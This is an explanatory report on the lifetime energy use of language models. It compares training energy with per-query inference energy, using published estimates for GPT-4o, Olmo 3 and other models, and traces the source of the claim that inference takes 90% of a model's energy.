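# The lifetime energy use of language models: training, inference, and the scaling of per-query estimates

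## What is counted when a language model's energy use is measured?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models. Training, the process that creates a model, uses a large amount of electricity over a few months. Answering users' messages, called inference, uses very little electricity each time but continues for as long as the company offers the model. Whether inference ever uses more electricity in total than training depends partly on how many messages people send and partly on which machines the estimate includes.

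### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts (W). Energy is the amount the device uses over time. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. *Measuring electricity*, a primer from the US Energy Information Administration, gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 200 Wh in five hours. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours, a megawatt-hour (MWh) is a million, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a billion. Engineers who test single chips tend to work in joules. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

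News reports about data centres often confuse power with energy. A building's power might be given as 100 megawatts, and if it runs at that level all day, it uses 2.4 GWh of energy.

The average American home bought 10,791 kWh of electricity in 2022, or 29.6 kWh a day, according to EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?*. The agency's table *2024 Average Monthly Bill* gives an average of 863 kWh a month, or 28.4 kWh a day. At about 29 kWh a day, a home draws an average of about 1.2 kilowatts, and one gigawatt-hour would run roughly 34,500 homes for a day. A common AI server holds eight H100s, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia makes for AI work, and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. At full power, one server uses about as much electricity as eight homes.

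### What happens to one query

A query is one message from a user and the model's reply. The model processes both as tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Epoch AI estimates that a token averages 0.75 words for OpenAI's models, so a 500-token reply is about 375 words.

The server processes a query in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel, and the server stores intermediate results about how they relate to one another in a temporary memory called the key-value (KV) cache. During decode, the model generates its reply one token at a time. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the steps cannot overlap, and at every step the chip has to load the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set by training) from memory again. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, and memory speed limits decode (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026,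 *The Cost of Context*). The chip runs at full capacity for a short time during prefill. During decode it draws less power but for much longer, and it spends most of that time loading data.

Two researchers at the insurer AXA's research group also compared the energy used to read a prompt with the energy used to write a reply. They ran two small open models on an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100, and sampled its power every millisecond. They first had the model write a single token, to isolate the energy used for reading. Then they repeated the run with a 128-token reply and subtracted the first measurement to find the energy used for writing. With vLLM, an efficient serving program, the chip read an input of about 112,000 tokens, the length of a book, in 3.54 seconds, using 1,005 joules (0.28 Wh). Writing one token used about 750 times as much energy as reading one, so writing a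 150-token reply, a longish paragraph, would use about as much energy as reading the entire book.

That ratio depends heavily on the set-up. With a less efficient serving program, it was between about 150 and 230 because reading used so much more energy. The chip was also serving one request at a time, which a commercial service would avoid. Ruf and Detyniecki leave the effect of sharing the chip among requests to future work.

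Commercial servers process many queries together in a batch, so each query accounts for only a share of the server's energy use. Batching reduces the energy per query mostly during decode. The chip has to load the parameters at every step whether it is writing one reply or a hundred, but with a hundred replies it produces a hundred tokens per load. In a hypothetical example, a server draws 6 kilowatts and takes 10 seconds to write replies to a batch of eight queries, using 16.7 Wh, or 2.1 Wh per query. At a batch size of 64, its power rises to 7 kilowatts and the replies take 20 seconds. The batch then uses 38.9 Wh, or 0.6 Wh per query.

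In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues measured 46 AI models in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia chips and found that larger batches can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five, but slow replies down. The gain levels off once the chip is fully busy. Memory also limits batch size, because each reply in progress needs its own KV cache. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), the energy used in decode grows with the length of the reply and with the accumulated cache, whose size depends on the batch and on how much text each query involves.

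On a busy service, queries arrive and finish at different moments, so there is no single batch to divide by. Chung and colleagues therefore wait until the server reaches a steady load, divide the energy its chips use by the number of tokens generated, and multiply the result by a reply's length to get the energy of that reply. Researchers without access to the server have to assume how queries share it. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the time a reply takes by an eighth of the server's power, assuming a batch size of eight as a practical midpoint. Assuming a batch of sixteen at the same speed and power would halve the estimate. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), a team at Microsoft, start instead from the number of tokens a whole server generates.

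### The system boundary

After dividing up a server's power, we still have to decide which machines to count. What an estimate counts is called its system boundary. The possible boundaries are easiest to picture as rings around the chip, each including everything inside it.

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, could measure most of the rings, because they work at Google. They took readings from the power supplies of the machines behind the company's Gemini assistant, added up the energy over a day or longer, and divided it by the number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025 they arrived at these amounts:

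| Ring | Energy added per prompt | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| The server's ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 0.20 Wh |
| Idle machines in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 0.22 Wh |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

Counting the host computer's energy is uncontroversial, since the AI chips cannot run without it, though many laboratory tests meter only the chips. Idle machines are harder to account for. A service with users around the world keeps spare machines switched on for surges and breakdowns, and it depends on them even when they are not processing queries. Google knows how long each machine sits idle and can spread the energy over all its prompts. Jegham and colleagues left idle chips out because they had no data on what a company does with chips that a model isn't using.

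For the fourth ring, analysts use power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the energy went to the computing equipment. Google's average is 1.09. Jegham and colleagues use 1.12 for the Microsoft data centres that host OpenAI's models, and 1.27 for DeepSeek's in China. The default in Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, an online calculator for the energy of AI models, is 1.45, labelled as a US average. The same computation uses a third more electricity at 1.45 than at 1.09. PUE does not capture waste inside the computing equipment. A data centre full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE, because the ratio counts their consumption as computing.

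Sources differ on the chips' share of the total. In Google's measurements it is 58%, and Chung and colleagues give 50 to 70% for data centres generally. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a 2026 guide published by Epoch AI, puts it at less than half and attributes a significant share of the rest to cooling. That is hard to reconcile with a PUE near 1.1, at which cooling and power losses together make up about 9% of the total. It fits much better with a PUE of 1.45, at which they make up 31%. An outsider who knows only the chip's rated power has to estimate the total with a multiplier. Epoch AI raises the H100's 700 watts to 1,275 to include the server, and to about 1,500 to include the data centre, slightly more than double the chip's rating. Google's measured multiplier, from working chips to everything in the table, is 1.72.

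The widest boundary includes the manufacture of the hardware. Factories use this energy before the first query arrives, so researchers must decide how many years of service to spread it over. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), a study of Google's machines, assumes a working life of six years. Most estimates include manufacture only when they count greenhouse gases. Elsworth and colleagues, for example, include the making of the chips and servers in their emissions figure but not in their energy figure of 0.24 Wh.

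Epoch AI argues that leaving out chip manufacturing omits little energy. TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI chips, used 24 billion kWh in 2023, an average of 2.7 gigawatts. The GPUs it made that year draw power in the same range, but they run for several years, and much of TSMC's output is unrelated to AI. The comparison is rough and covers only one company in a long supply chain, but it suggests that running the chips takes more energy than making them.

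Even the broadest measurements usually leave out some energy use. Elsworth and colleagues exclude the internet connection that carries the message and the phone or laptop on which the user reads the reply, because Google does not control them.

Two correctly calculated figures for energy per query can differ widely. Elsworth and colleagues reported 0.24 Wh for their own service, but got 0.10 Wh when they recalculated it in the style of a laboratory benchmark. The lower figure counts only the working chips, and it covers only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. Using the full boundary would raise the figure for those data centres to about 0.17 Wh, while counting chips alone across all data centres gives 0.14 Wh. Widening the boundary therefore multiplies the result by about 1.7, and including every data centre multiplies it by another 1.4.

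Studies also differ in what they count as a query. In *Inference Water and Energy Use*, Chun, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) report a median of 0.33 Wh per query for OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in July 2026. Their boundary is about as wide as Google's, but their sample includes image and audio requests as well as text, and they collected it more than a year later. The difference between Google's 0.24 Wh and OpenAI's 0.33 Wh is therefore not evidence that one company runs its machines more efficiently than the other.

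### Training and the lifetime total

Training energy can also be counted in different ways. The count can cover only the final training run, the single large computation that produces the released model, or all development compute, which also includes experiments, failed runs and models that are never released. Ostrovsky reports Epoch AI estimates for three developers, OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, in which final training accounts for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute. If energy use is proportional to spending, the wider definition makes training energy more than four times as large. It also makes the energy harder to allocate, because a failed experiment may shape several later models and there is no set rule for how much of its energy to assign to each.

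With those choices made, the energy a model uses over its lifetime is its training energy plus, for every day the company serves it, the number of queries that day times the energy per query:

$$E_{\text{life}} = E_{\text{train}} + \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d \, e_d$$

Here $E_{\text{train}}$ is the energy used for training, with or without development. $D$ is the number of days in service, $q_d$ the number of queries on day $d$, and $e_d$ the average energy per query that day. The first term is fixed once training ends because, as Epoch AI notes, a model does not wear out with use. The second term grows with each query, and a million queries at 0.3 Wh each use 300 kWh, about what ten American homes use in a day. Both $q_d$ and $e_d$ vary by day because the number of users changes and engineers keep finding ways to serve the same model with less electricity.

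If $E_{\text{train}}$ includes cooling, $e_d$ must include it too. The average in $e_d$ must also be a mean, whereas Google and OpenAI both report a median as their main figure. Elsworth and colleagues prefer the median because a few very demanding prompts pull the mean far from typical use. But a total has to include the full energy use of those prompts. If nine queries use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth uses 5 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh. Multiplying the median by ten gives 2 Wh, but the server has used 6.8 Wh.

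Ostrovsky's estimate of about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot already includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Using it for $e_d$ and then adding $E_{\text{train}}$ would count some of the same electricity twice. Chun and colleagues discuss the energy of pretraining, the main stage of training, separately from their 0.33 Wh estimate, so their boundary suits the formula better.

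## How many queries does it take for inference to use more energy than training?

Inference energy grows with every query and training energy does not, so with enough queries, inference will use more energy than any training run. Jegham and colleagues use this reasoning when they say inference is becoming the main source of AI's environmental impact, and *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) starts from the same argument. Both repeat an estimate that inference can account for up to 90% of a model's lifetime energy use.

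The argument holds for any model that stays in service indefinitely. But companies replace their models, some within a year, so inference uses more energy than training only if a model receives enough queries before it is replaced.

### The break-even point

The break-even point is the number of queries at which total inference energy equals training energy. Suppose every query uses the same energy $e$, and the model receives $q$ queries every day. Setting the training and inference terms of the lifetime formula equal gives the break-even number of queries, $N^*$, and dividing by the daily traffic gives the break-even time in days, $D^*$:

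$$N^* = \frac{E_{\text{train}}}{e} \qquad\qquad D^* = \frac{N^*}{q} = \frac{E_{\text{train}}}{q\,e}$$

If the company keeps the model in service for $D$ days at that rate, inference accounts for a share $D/(D+D^*)$ of lifetime energy use. The share is one half at the break-even time $D^*$ and reaches 90% only at $9D^*$.

Because $e$ is in the denominator, more efficient inference raises the break-even number of queries. Halving the energy per query doubles the number of queries needed to match the energy used in training.

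### GPT-4o

OpenAI has not published the training energy of GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Epoch AI estimated in February 2025 that training runs for comparable models drew 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months. It did not know how many chips OpenAI used for GPT-4o, so it relied on chip counts for two models of similar scale, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the original GPT-4. The duration is plausible, since *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives 90 to 100 days for the original GPT-4. Over 90 days, the estimated power draw comes to between 43.2 and 54 GWh, about what 4,000 to 5,000 American homes use in a year.

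We can check the estimate of 43 to 54 GWh against the amount of computing the run required. In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending on computing, Epoch AI put GPT-4o's final training run at between $10^{25}$ and $5 \times 10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. An H100 can perform 989 trillion of these a second at its peak and typically achieves 30 to 50% of that in training. At 40%, and at 1,500 watts per chip including the data centre, the run would have used between about 10 and 53 GWh. The estimate is at the top of that range, so the true figure may well be lower, although a run on older chips would have used more.

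For inference, Epoch AI multiplies its estimate of 0.3 Wh per query by the 1 billion messages a day that ChatGPT users were sending in late 2024. That is 0.3 GWh a day, or a continuous 12.5 megawatts. Epoch AI stops at comparing the two power figures, but the break-even point follows directly:

$$N^* = \frac{43.2 \text{ to } 54 \text{ GWh}}{0.3 \text{ Wh}} = 144 \text{ to } 180 \text{ billion queries}$$

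At a billion queries a day, GPT-4o's inference would use as much energy as its training after 144 to 180 days. With the lowest training estimate, 10 GWh, this would take about five weeks.

GPT-4o stayed in service much longer than that. According to OpenAI (2026), it left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about 640 days after its launch in May 2024. For the last six months, though, it received little traffic. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and brought it back after paying users complained, but by January 2026 only 0.1% of users were choosing it on a given day. Its main period of service was therefore about 450 days, still two and a half to three times the break-even time. OpenAI plans to keep it available to software developers through its programming interface (API) until 14 January 2027.

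Traffic was also far from constant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. At that rate, inference uses 0.75 GWh a day and break-even comes after 58 to 72 days. But traffic was much lower in GPT-4o's first months. PPC Land, an online trade publication, reports that weekly message volume rose by more than 500% in the year to July 2025, which implies about 0.4 billion messages a day in July 2024. If traffic grew smoothly between those two levels and every message went to GPT-4o, break-even came 240 to 275 days after the model's launch, in January or February 2025.

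On the same path, users sent about 515 billion messages between GPT-4o's release and its replacement by GPT-5. At 0.3 Wh each, these messages used about 155 GWh, around three times the energy of the final training run. Some of them went to other models, such as the smaller GPT-4o mini. Jegham and colleagues assign 70% of messages to GPT-4o, which lowers the total to 108 GWh, at least twice the training energy. These totals leave out queries that reached GPT-4o through the API or Microsoft's products.

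### GPT-3 and small open models

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a simpler but now historical case. Jegham and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,287 MWh for its training, about 2.5% to 3% of the GPT-4o figure. At 0.3 Wh per query, inference would use that much energy after 4.3 billion queries, about four days of ChatGPT's traffic in late 2024. But nobody served GPT-3 that efficiently in 2020. The nearest measurement is for BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size, which used about 4 Wh per query on a research cluster that processed requests one at a time. At 4 Wh, GPT-3's inference would match its training energy after only 320 million queries, or about a month for a service with 10 million queries a day.

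*Power Hungry Processing* (2023) calculated similar numbers for four versions of BLOOMz, a variant of BLOOM, that were small enough to run on one chip. It compared their training energy with measurements of their inference energy. The smallest, with 560 million parameters, would use as much energy for inference as for training after about 205 million inferences, and the largest, with 7 billion, after about 593 million.

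Two years later Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, tested how much the break-even number depends on the way a company serves a model. They used OLMo 2 7B, a model that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI had trained with 157 MWh. They loaded it onto a single H100 and sent it the same 2,400 chat prompts at different rates, metering only the chip:

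| Requests per second | Energy per request | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 Wh | 1.05 billion |
| 8 | 0.02 Wh | 7.7 billion |
| All 2,400 at once | 0.0075 Wh | 20.9 billion |

Every row has the same model and training energy. Larger batches cut the energy per request, so the break-even number rises twentyfold. A small service that answers one request a second on a single chip would need 33 years to reach even the lowest number.

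Developers can also deliberately raise the break-even number. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than a model of its size needs for efficient training, because the extra training makes a small model more capable without increasing the energy needed to run it. At full load, its break-even number is 276 billion requests, compared with 13 billion for the larger but less heavily trained Llama 2 13B.

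### What reverses the result

GPT-4o's inference energy overtook its training energy because hundreds of millions of people used it. If a model with the same training energy received 10 million queries a day, its inference energy would take 39 to 49 years to match its training energy. To match it within 450 days, the model would need an average of 320 to 400 million queries a day, which few products receive. Most research models never receive close to that many. *Position* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026), which calls for life-cycle assessment of AI models, observes that experiments and training account for most of the energy AI researchers use, because researchers do not deploy their models at scale.

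Quick replacement has a similar effect. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, about 190 days after releasing it. Its successor, GPT-5.1, had come out in November 2025, so GPT-5 was the newest main model for only about 100 days. For inference to use as much energy as training in that time, a model with GPT-4o's training energy would need 1.4 to 1.8 billion queries a day. ChatGPT's traffic by then was more than enough, but few other services could have matched it.

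The result is most fragile when the training side includes development compute. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured a development share of 82% for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models, in line with the estimates by Epoch AI for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If GPT-4o's final run was a quarter of the computing behind it, and the rest used energy at the same rate, the training side rises to between 173 and 216 GWh. The break-even times then change as follows, at 0.3 Wh per query:

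| Queries a day | Final training run only | All development compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 39–49 years | 158–197 years |
| 1 billion | 144–180 days | 576–720 days |
| 2.5 billion | 58–72 days | 230–288 days |

At a billion queries a day, GPT-4o's inference would have taken longer than the 450 days it spent as OpenAI's main model to use more energy than its training and experiments combined. On the more realistic growth path, inference would have used 155 GWh, which is less than even the lower estimate of 173 GWh for training and experiments. This comparison attributes too much energy to GPT-4o, since some of the experiments must also have helped OpenAI build later models. Still, the claim that inference overtook training is well supported for GPT-4o only if "training" means the final run.

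### One more query, or one more model

Someone deciding whether to send a query to GPT-4o has no reason to count the energy used to train the model, because OpenAI has already used it. Economists call this a sunk cost. The query's marginal energy, the amount it adds to the total, is about 0.3 Wh.

The average energy per query does include training. Fernandez and colleagues calculate it by adding the energy of training and experimentation, divided by the number of queries over the model's lifetime, to the energy of a single query, along with a share of the energy used to make the hardware. Without the hardware, the formula is

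$$\bar{e} = e + \frac{E_{\text{train}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of queries the model has answered. At the break-even point the average is exactly twice the marginal figure, or 0.6 Wh for GPT-4o. After 515 billion queries it falls to about 0.4 Wh, or to between 0.64 and 0.72 Wh with all development compute included. The more people use the model, the closer the average gets to 0.3 Wh.

A company planning its next model has not yet used the electricity, so for that decision training is as avoidable as inference. Suppose a developer could spend 50 GWh on a new model that uses 0.1 Wh less per query than the old one. It would save energy overall only after 500 billion queries, which is 500 days at a billion a day. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) sets out the same calculation for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one:

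$$T^* = \frac{E_{\text{extra}} \times 3{,}600{,}000}{j_{\text{ref}} - j_{\text{student}}}$$

$E_{\text{extra}}$ is the additional training energy in kilowatt-hours, the factor of 3,600,000 converts it to joules, and the denominator is the energy saved per token. In the paper's measurements, a 7-billion-parameter model used 0.68 joules per token and a 1-billion-parameter model used 0.27, so the smaller model would make up for an extra megawatt-hour of training after about 9 billion tokens. This holds only if the smaller model can replace the larger one, and in these tests it could not, because the distilled 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.70 for quality and the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.90.

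Companies make this kind of choice on a much larger scale. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, interviewed for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, describes a trade-off between pretraining, post-training (the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant) and inference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) argues that OpenAI made GPT-5 by applying much heavier post-training to a smaller model, and mentions lower inference costs as one possible reason.

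Users as a group may somewhat influence these decisions, because a company presumably plans its next model with demand in mind. If millions of people used chatbots much less, developers might train fewer or smaller models. A single query has no measurable effect on what developers train, so the marginal figure is still the right one for a single user.

### Models that share a base

The formulas treat each model as if it had its own training run, but many models start from the same pretrained base. According to Morrison, Smith and Strubell's measurements of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used 1,515 MWh to train a shared base with 32 billion parameters. Turning that base into Instruct, an ordinary assistant, took another 5.7 MWh, and turning it into Think, a reasoning model that writes out long workings before it answers, took 98 MWh.

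At an illustrative 0.3 Wh per query, Instruct's inference energy equals its training energy after 19 million queries if training includes only its own post-training, and after 5.1 billion if it also includes the whole base model. For Think, the numbers are 330 million and 5.4 billion. Both counts are valid, but adding the whole base to both models would count the same 1,515 MWh twice.

OpenAI's products raise the same problem. Epoch AI presumes that the company built its reasoning models o1 and o3-mini on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, adding between 1% and 30% of the base model's training compute. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, after GPT-4.5 OpenAI did not train another base model from scratch until GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 therefore probably reused existing bases. If all of the base's training energy is counted toward GPT-5, GPT-5's successors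 appear to need almost no training energy, and their inference energy exceeds it very quickly.

One solution is to compare the total training energy of a model family with all the queries its members answer. The two Olmo 3 models together would break even after 5.4 billion queries at 0.3 Wh, however people divided their queries between them. By the same logic, GPT-4o's training energy should also be compared with queries to the reasoning models built on it, which would make it break even sooner. However, it is not always clear which models belong to a family. A developer may use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the smaller model's total should then include the energy used to train the larger one.

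## What is known about the real split between training and inference?

GPT-4o's inference very probably used more energy than its final training run. Jegham and colleagues repeat a much stronger claim, that inference can take up to 90% of a model's lifetime energy. The 90% figure comes from an estimate of spending, not energy, made before ChatGPT existed.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Jegham and colleagues cite two sources for the figure. One is CodeCarbon, a program that estimates the emissions of a computing job from data about the device and the local electricity grid. A programmer could use it on a training run or a batch of queries, but the program itself is not evidence of how energy typically divides between training and inference.

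The other reference is a study of inference energy published in a journal in 2023. In the 2021 version, *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) wrote that "inference accounts for up to 90% of the costs", citing a 2020 online talk by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, on reducing the cost of inference. By the time the claim appeared in *How Hungry is AI?*, it was about energy instead of costs.

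Desislavov and colleagues estimated the energy of a single inference, so their study could not have confirmed the figure for energy. They counted the arithmetic operations that image classifiers and language models from the 2010s and early 2020s needed to process one input, then divided by the rated efficiency of Nvidia's chips. To calculate a share of lifetime energy, they would also have needed to know how often people use each model. They called the number of inferences per person very difficult to estimate and left it for future work. They did argue that inference must use more energy than training overall, because companies train a model once and may run it millions of times.

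*Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Datacenters* (2022), a survey of how data centres share out their chips, also takes its figure from AWS, putting inference at "more than 90%" of the infrastructure cost of machine learning as a service. An older version of the estimate appeared in March 2019, when AWS announced new servers containing Nvidia's T4, a chip designed for inference. AIwire's *AWS Upgrades its GPU-Backed AI Inference Platform* (2019) put inference at 80 to 90% of the cost of machine learning at scale, but gave no data or method. The same sentence quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that inference "is the big market". AWS and Nvidia were both selling inference hardware that week, though the estimate may still have been right about their customers' bills.

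Those customers mostly used models for tasks other than chat, and the 2022 survey lists personalised recommendations, face recognition and translation as typical uses. The largest image classifier that Desislavov and colleagues examined needed about one trillion operations per image, while Epoch AI estimates that a GPT-4o reply takes about 100 trillion. The computation used in training has also grown enormously, so a ratio from 2019 is a poor guide to today's ratio.

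The figure also changed in scope. The 2019 estimate covered everything a company spends on machine learning, while Jegham and colleagues apply it to the life of one model. Others have changed its scope again. The Chancery Lane Project's *Beyond legal*, an article from a legal non-profit, gives 80 to 90% as the share of energy that now goes to inference, but does not attribute the number to a particular source.

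### Why cost is a poor guide to energy

A cloud customer usually pays for a chip by the hour, whether or not the chip is busy. A training job keeps its chips busy until it ends, while a service with users has to keep chips ready during quiet periods. Suppose a company rents nine chips for inference and one for training at the same price. Inference then makes up 90% of the bill. If the inference chips draw 40% of their maximum power on average and the training chip draws 90%, inference uses 80% of the energy.

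The error grows when spending is split more evenly between training and inference. Jegham and colleagues assume that H100s draw only 45 to 60% of their maximum power while serving a large model. If a company spent equally on training and inference, and its chips drew 90% of maximum power in training and 50% in inference, inference would use 36% of the energy.

Older chips can have the opposite effect. Jegham and colleagues infer from the speed of GPT-4o mini's replies that OpenAI ran it on older A100 servers, and estimate that on long queries it used about 20% more energy than the larger GPT-4o. A company that has already paid for its old chips may record a low cost for queries that use a lot of electricity.

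Ostrovsky notes that energy costs little compared with hardware. Spending on computing therefore mostly reflects how many chips a company uses, for how long, and what they cost. It can show that one activity is many times larger than another, but it is too crude to show whether inference takes 45% or 60% of the electricity.

### One model

The table converts the previous section's estimates for GPT-4o into shares of lifetime energy. It compares inference with the final training run (43 to 54 GWh) and with all development compute (173 to 216 GWh). The last row uses the projection by Jegham and colleagues for 2025, which assumes 772 billion queries and more energy per query.

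| Inference energy | Inference share, final run only | Inference share, all development compute |
|---|---|---|
| 108 GWh (70% of ChatGPT messages, 0.3 Wh each) | 67–71% | 33–38% |
| 155 GWh (all ChatGPT messages, 0.3 Wh each) | 74–78% | 42–47% |
| 392–463 GWh (2025 projection, 0.5–0.6 Wh each) | 88–91% | 64–73% |

Jegham and colleagues' figures put inference at about 90% of GPT-4o's lifetime energy use if training means only the final run. But they projected that GPT-4o's traffic would grow until December 2025, and OpenAI replaced it in August. At 0.3 Wh per query, GPT-4o would have needed 1.3 to 1.6 trillion queries for inference to reach 90%, while ChatGPT users sent about 515 billion messages during its main period of service. With that traffic, inference exceeds 90% only under the lowest estimate of training energy, 10 GWh.

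If we count only the final training run, inference therefore used more energy than training for GPT-4o in every row. If we also count the experiments, whether inference used more depends on the energy per query, which outsiders can only estimate.

Newer models take more energy to train. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around $10^{26}$ operations, two to ten times Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o. On H100s running at 40% of peak speed and drawing 1,500 watts each, such a run would use about 105 GWh. Inference at 0.3 Wh per query would use the same amount after 350 billion queries.

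Some training runs use even more energy. According to Ostrovsky, the final run of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. He does not say whether this means household electricity or all energy. Desislavov and colleagues put an American's total energy use, including transport and heating, at about 80,000 kWh a year, which would make the run about 320 GWh. If he meant only household electricity, the run would have used less than 20 GWh, too little for its size. At 320 GWh, it would take more than a trillion queries for Grok 4's inference to use as much energy as the final run. That is about 14 months of ChatGPT's traffic at its mid-2025 rate.

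The French developer Mistral came closer than most companies to publishing a model's whole footprint when it released a life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2 in July 2025. In February 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison still considered it the best data from a major AI company. But Willison (2026) complained that Mistral had not separated training energy from inference energy, so the assessment does not show the split. Mytton adds in *Energy use of AI inference* that Mistral reported life-cycle emissions for a short chat session, which are hard to compare with the watt-hours that Google and OpenAI report.

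Even a breakdown of emissions would not give the energy split, because electricity is cleaner in some places than in others. Suppose a company uses 10 GWh to train a model on a grid that emits 50 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, and another 10 GWh to serve it on a grid that emits 400 grams. Training and inference each use half the energy, but inference causes 89% of the emissions.

### One company

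A company's split between training and inference differs from a single model's, because the company continues research and training while it serves its last model. Some of the models it trains never reach users.

The Chancery Lane Project reports that in 2019–2021, Google measured about 60% of its machine learning energy going to inference and 40% to training. These figures predate chatbots and cover machine learning across the company, but they are still the closest thing to a direct test of the 90% claim. Inference's share was well below 90%, even though Google had billions of users.

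In *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers* (2018), Facebook's engineers showed that server demand for inference was rising and expected it to account for a significant fraction of future demand. Many of their inference jobs ran on ordinary processors, which could respond quickly and switch between tasks, so estimating Facebook's split between training and inference by counting its AI chips would have missed much of the inference.

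The company, by then renamed Meta, later reported in *Sustainable AI* (Wu et al., 2022) that the power capacity of its AI infrastructure was split into roughly 10% for experimentation, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Capacity is the maximum power the machines can draw, not the energy they use, but a 70% share for inference is also well short of 90%.

The Chancery Lane Project expects Google's inference share to be above 60% now, because reasoning models write far more tokens per request. But training has grown too. Ostrovsky writes that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, or risen about eightfold in three years. Over about the same time, ChatGPT grew twentyfold, from 50 million weekly users to roughly a billion. If energy use per user had stayed the same, inference energy would have grown faster than the energy of the final training run. But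 the number of users is only a rough guide, because engineers have cut the energy of simple queries and some users have moved to agents that need much more.

Final training runs account for less than a quarter of development spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If energy use is proportional to spending, inference at these companies must use more than four times as much energy as the final runs before it exceeds the total for development, including experiments.

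The GPT-4o figures allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's split. If the company used 173 to 216 GWh a year on development, and ChatGPT handled a billion messages a day at 0.3 Wh each, ChatGPT would use 110 GWh a year, or 34 to 39% of the combined total. At 2.5 billion messages a day, its share would rise to between 56 and 61%. If development energy also doubled, the share would fall back to between 39 and 44%. These estimates leave out software developers who use OpenAI's models through its API, so the true inference shares would be higher. They still show that a company can have hundreds of millions of users and use more electricity on development than on answering them.

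Sales growth may be a sign that inference's share of energy use is rising. Epoch AI's fitted growth rates for annualised revenue range from 2.2-fold a year at Z.ai to 10.6-fold at Anthropic. A company whose sales grow tenfold in a year is probably running many more queries, while the power for a frontier training run has only doubled. But revenue depends on prices as well as use, and the company may spend much of the new income on research.

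No developer has yet published measurements of both training and inference that would replace these rough estimates. Google's researchers measured the energy used by prompts to the Gemini assistant, while Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models. *A full accounting of models GPU use*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the Olmo 3 researchers did not study inference. Jegham and colleagues point out that corporate environmental reports tend to combine emissions from a whole cloud business, without separating models or types of work.

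Whether inference uses more energy than training therefore depends on the company. It probably does at a firm that serves many users and trains only small models. The Allen Institute is at the other extreme, since it uses a lot of energy for development and has no product on the scale of ChatGPT. For the leading chatbot companies, the public evidence does not show whether training or inference uses more.

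### Dividing development energy among queries

Some analysts give each query a share of the development energy, as in the formula for average energy per query, instead of comparing totals for training and inference. They have to choose which energy to count and how many queries to divide it by.

A model's total number of queries is unknown until the company withdraws the model. The energy of GPT-4o's final training run comes to between 0.43 and 0.54 Wh per query when spread over its first 100 billion queries, and about 0.1 Wh when spread over 515 billion. An analyst who calculates training energy per query soon after launch will make the model look wasteful unless they forecast its future use.

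A company can avoid the forecast by dividing one year's development energy by the same year's queries. At 2.5 billion queries a day, 50 GWh of training adds about 0.05 Wh to each query, and 200 GWh of development adds about 0.22 Wh. This method suits a company that trains models continuously, but it assigns today's queries the energy used to develop models that users don't have yet.

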